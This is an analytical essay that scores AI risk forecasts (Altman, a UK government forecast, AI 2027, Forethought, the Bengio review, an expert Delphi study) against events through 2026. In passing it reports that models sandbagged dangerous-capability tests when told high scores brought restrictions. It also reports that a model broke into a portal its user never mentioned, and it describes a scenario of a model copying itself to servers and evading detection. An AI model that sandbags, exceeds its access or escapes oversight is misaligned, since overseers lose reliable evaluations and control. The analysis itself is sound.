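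Two of his expectations were too vague to test. He thought AI could change the balance of power between nations but did not say how to measure the change, and he did not assign effects on employment to any one stage.

### Altman on persuasion

In an October 2023 post, which the University of Birmingham reproduces, Sam Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion before it became superhuman at general intelligence. His prediction holds up well in one setting. By 2026, AI could out-persuade elite human debaters in typed conversations but still could not do open-ended research to the standard of human experts.

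Whether it did so "well before" depends on when AI becomes superhuman at general intelligence, which is unknown. The AI also won mainly through speed rather than unusual charm or insight, so the result doesn't meet some definitions of superhuman persuasion.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay by a co-author of that scenario, argues that persuasion could go much further. The most charismatic person alive, like the fastest sprinter, is only the most extreme case in a population of limited size. It would be a strange coincidence if that person had also reached the limit of what is possible. This is a good argument against assuming a ceiling at the human level, but it doesn't show how much higher the ceiling is or whether voters would listen.

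Altman also predicted "some very strange outcomes", which almost anything could satisfy. The best candidates are unintended effects of chatbots. Bengio and colleagues report that some users of AI companions have developed delusions or strong emotional dependence, and that some people have killed themselves after long interactions with chatbots. Investigations were continuing when the review came out. The cases fit Altman's October 2025 worry about accidental persuasion better than they fit his original post.

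### The British forecast for 2025

The UK government analysts were right that digital risks would come first. Fraud, fake sexual images and cyberattacks had caused the clearest harm by the end of 2025. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had made a fake intimate image of them.

The analysts' two numerical forecasts also held. They thought it unlikely (25–35%) that AI would fully automate hacking by 2025, and nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack by then. They were almost certain that physical supply chains would continue to hinder sophisticated terrorist attacks, and no known case contradicts them. However, one outcome cannot show that the probability for hacking was right, because forecasts of 5% or 45% would have fit it equally well.

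The analysts also expected criminals to have less success using AI to create new kinds of malicious software. By late 2025, security researchers had found experimental malware that requested new code from an AI service while running, to avoid detection. The forecast was still broadly right, because the AI provider could disrupt the malware by closing the attacker's account.

The analysts did worse on politics. They expected political risks to become as significant as digital ones by 2025, but the influence operations that investigators found mostly reached few people. The forecast might still be correct if "significant" includes a gradual loss of trust in information, which the analysts also feared but gave no way to measure.

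They were also almost certain that AI would let less skilled attackers do things they previously could not. Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether this had happened by the end of 2025. The case of the French-speaking hacktivist in spring 2026 is a plausible example, but it came after the deadline.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, graded its own forecasts for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that progress on numerical measures had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of the other predictions were on pace. The graders weighted each category of prediction equally because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. Weighting each prediction equally would have given an average of 75%.

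The errors went in both directions. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that survey respondents were also too optimistic about this test. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

The graders judged that AI had become very good at helping people hack, as the scenario had predicted for late 2025. They also considered the scenario's prediction about biological weapons on track, because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their safeguards. That grade is generous, since both companies had raised them as a precaution.

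AI's contribution to AI research was behind the scenario's schedule when the group published its grades in early 2026. A randomised trial by METR had found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used the AI coding tools of early 2025. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which looks close to the 1.9-fold boost in the scenario by the end of 2026.

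The two numbers measure different things, though. The scenario compares the pace of research on algorithms with and without AI's help. METR compared Anthropic's overall progress in two periods, and that progress also reflects larger training runs and any other changes at the company. AI may therefore have sped up research on algorithms by more or less than in the scenario, depending on how much of the doubling it caused.

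The scenario described turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers in late 2026, but employment of young American developers had already fallen by nearly a fifth by July 2025.

An Astral Codex Ten essay had predicted that AI would scare people with hacking before it scared them with bioterrorism. Its reasons were that AI was improving quickly at coding, that hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. Hacking did cause harm first. But the essay also expected hacking to push governments to set some rules for AI before biological weapons became a problem. AI companies did roughly the opposite, applying their first major threshold safeguards to biology.

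The essay was less accurate about models that anyone can download. It said they were a year or two behind the leading companies' models and predicted that the gap would persist. In cybersecurity, the gap in 2026 was about half a year.

Most of the scenario's predictions are not yet due. The next is for January 2027, when the fictional company's safety team finds that its newest model could hack into servers, copy itself there and avoid detection. In late 2025, real models could not reliably complete important steps in this process, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Concerns about mass persuasion first appear in the scenario in August 2027.

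FutureSearch, an outside forecasting group, had expected slower progress and found the scenario far-fetched. A year later, it wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality (FutureSearch, 2026).

### Forethought's three paths

Forethought published its three paths in December 2025 as illustrations, not predictions, so only about a year of evidence bears on them.

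The silent intelligence explosion, in which AI has only modest effects until a sudden breakthrough, looks less likely than it did. By the end of 2026, AI was already causing problems for governments, software maintainers and probably young job-seekers. However, these effects might still count as modest, since Forethought did not define the word. National employment and elections still looked much as they had before, and Anthropic's research had sped up largely out of public view.

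There is little sign of the turbocharged economy, in which growth rises across many sectors and large numbers of people lose their jobs. The early job losses affected beginners in a few occupations and came mainly from reduced hiring. They could be the start of such an economy, but they would also occur if AI's economic effects stayed small.

The figures on use fit the path on which AI first changes how people find information. About 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week in 2025, up from 200 million a year earlier, and AI adoption exceeded half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. But this path also requires AI to become part of how institutions decide and coordinate, which figures on use alone do not show. Adoption also varied widely and was below 10% in many poorer countries.

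### Why the observed order may mislead

The column of declarations partly reflects what companies chose to look for. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but a company can only declare that a model has reached a threshold if its framework includes that threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, stopped covering persuasion in April 2025, so the empty cell for persuasion is weak evidence that the capability came late.

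Government testing can correct some of this. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts on tasks such as writing laboratory protocols, so its results do not depend on a developer's choice of test. It is harder to correct for models' increasing ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous capabilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A capability could therefore exist for some time before anyone measured it.

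Some harms are also much easier to see than others. A hacker leaves traces in a network, and the victim usually has a reason to investigate. A voter who changes her mind after reading a false story may not remember the story, let alone report it. Fraud victims often stay silent out of embarrassment, and a graduate who never gets an interview cannot tell whether AI was the reason. Cyberattacks may look further along than persuasion and job loss partly because they are easier to see.

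The cell for biological weapons would be empty whether safeguards had worked or there was no danger. Open-weight models offer a partial test of which explanation is right, because users can remove their safeguards. Specialised AI tools for biology offer another, because only 3% of the 375 tools in one survey had any safeguards.

If weak safeguards were the only thing preventing ordinary people from carrying out a biological attack, these models and tools should eventually lead to attempts. No attempts are publicly known, which is some evidence that other obstacles still matter. But few people want to carry out such an attack, and preparing one could take years, so we can infer little about the risk from a short period without attacks.

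Delays in disclosure can also change the order. Anthropic revealed the spying operation of September 2025 two months after detecting it, and OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach after 83 days. METR reported in November 2026 on an acceleration that had begun about a year earlier. If the table listed when events happened instead of when they were first measured, faster AI research would move from last place to late 2025, before Claude Mythos and the ARTEX attacks. Something equally important may be happening now and not become public until late 2027.

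Finally, people can change the order by acting on a forecast, as Forethought recommends. Anthropic tried something similar in April 2026 when it gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. A forecast may then look wrong because people prepared for what it predicted.

### Two expert assessments

Bengio and colleagues found a similar order in the real-world evidence. They considered the evidence robust for harm from AI-generated media and for software vulnerabilities, and described the use of AI for manipulation as documented but not widespread. For biological weapons, they relied mainly on tests and on developers' inability to rule out the danger. They thought current models lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, in which AI operates outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it.

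Their most useful addition is an assessment of how much AI contributed to trends in 2024 and 2025. They thought it very likely that AI had contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, and likely that it had contributed to influence operations. They judged its contribution to the theft of data and passwords to be limited and probably secondary to other causes. The volume of data stolen by ten major families of ransomware, software that locks or steals files for payment, had risen by 92.7%, but attributing the whole increase to AI would greatly exaggerate its role.

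Events in 2026 have made parts of the review out of date. It cited Anthropic's planning trial as evidence of substantial help with biological weapons and called for larger studies. The Active Site trial was larger and found no clear benefit in laboratory work. In cybersecurity, by contrast, ARTEX let attackers automate much more of their work. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* reports Bengio's concern that models' ability to help hackers had grown far faster than people's ability to detect and block such help. The Medicare breach does not contradict the review's judgement on loss of control, because nothing suggests that OpenAI had lost the ability to stop its agent.

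The Delphi study of 272 experts, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, ranked risks by severity, not by order of arrival. The experts counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. No event in the table approaches a million deaths, so the study's high estimates are consistent with the small harms in the table.

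Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, reports how the estimates changed if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Five risks still had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe:

- dangerous capabilities in AI systems (12%);
- weapons and cyberattacks (12%);
- environmental harm (12%);
- inequality and unemployment (11%);
- concentration of power (11%).

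False information was among the five most severe risks if nothing changed, but it is not on this list. The experts apparently thought ordinary precautions would help more against false information than against unemployment.

The study cannot show whether hacking or biological weapons should worry people more, because it put them in the same category. They are the two challenges whose order changes most between the table's columns. Peter Slattery, a co-author, told Burnham that the researchers were not saying "these things are definitely going to happen".

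### Challenges that overlap

The dates in the table better fit Adam Bales's view that the challenges will overlap than the idea that they will arrive one at a time. In the three months from September 2026, while all the earlier problems continued, Anthropic published its biological cases, Australia learned of the Medicare breach, attackers disrupted the European Commission, a false video spread in Texas, and Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold.

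One reason is that the same skill can cause several problems. A model that writes and tests code well can speed up AI research, find software flaws and break into a portal that its user never mentioned. A forecaster who expects these effects to arrive years apart needs to explain what would delay some of them.

Overlap in time does not show that the challenges make one another worse, but there is some evidence from cybersecurity that they do. Criminals have used cloned voices to trick administrators into handing over login details, so better fakes make hacking easier. Flaws found by AI led to hurried patches, one of which apparently caused the outage at the National Security Agency. Bales also proposes a longer chain, in which unemployment alienates people and so makes them easier to deceive, but this remains a hypothesis.

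Slattery describes competition between companies and countries as a risk "that creates other risks", because it encourages them to move fast and neglect safety. A shared cause like this would make several failures more likely to happen together.

The Delphi experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If each chance were exactly 10% and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If the catastrophes could only happen together, the chance would be 10%, but all 18 would happen at once.
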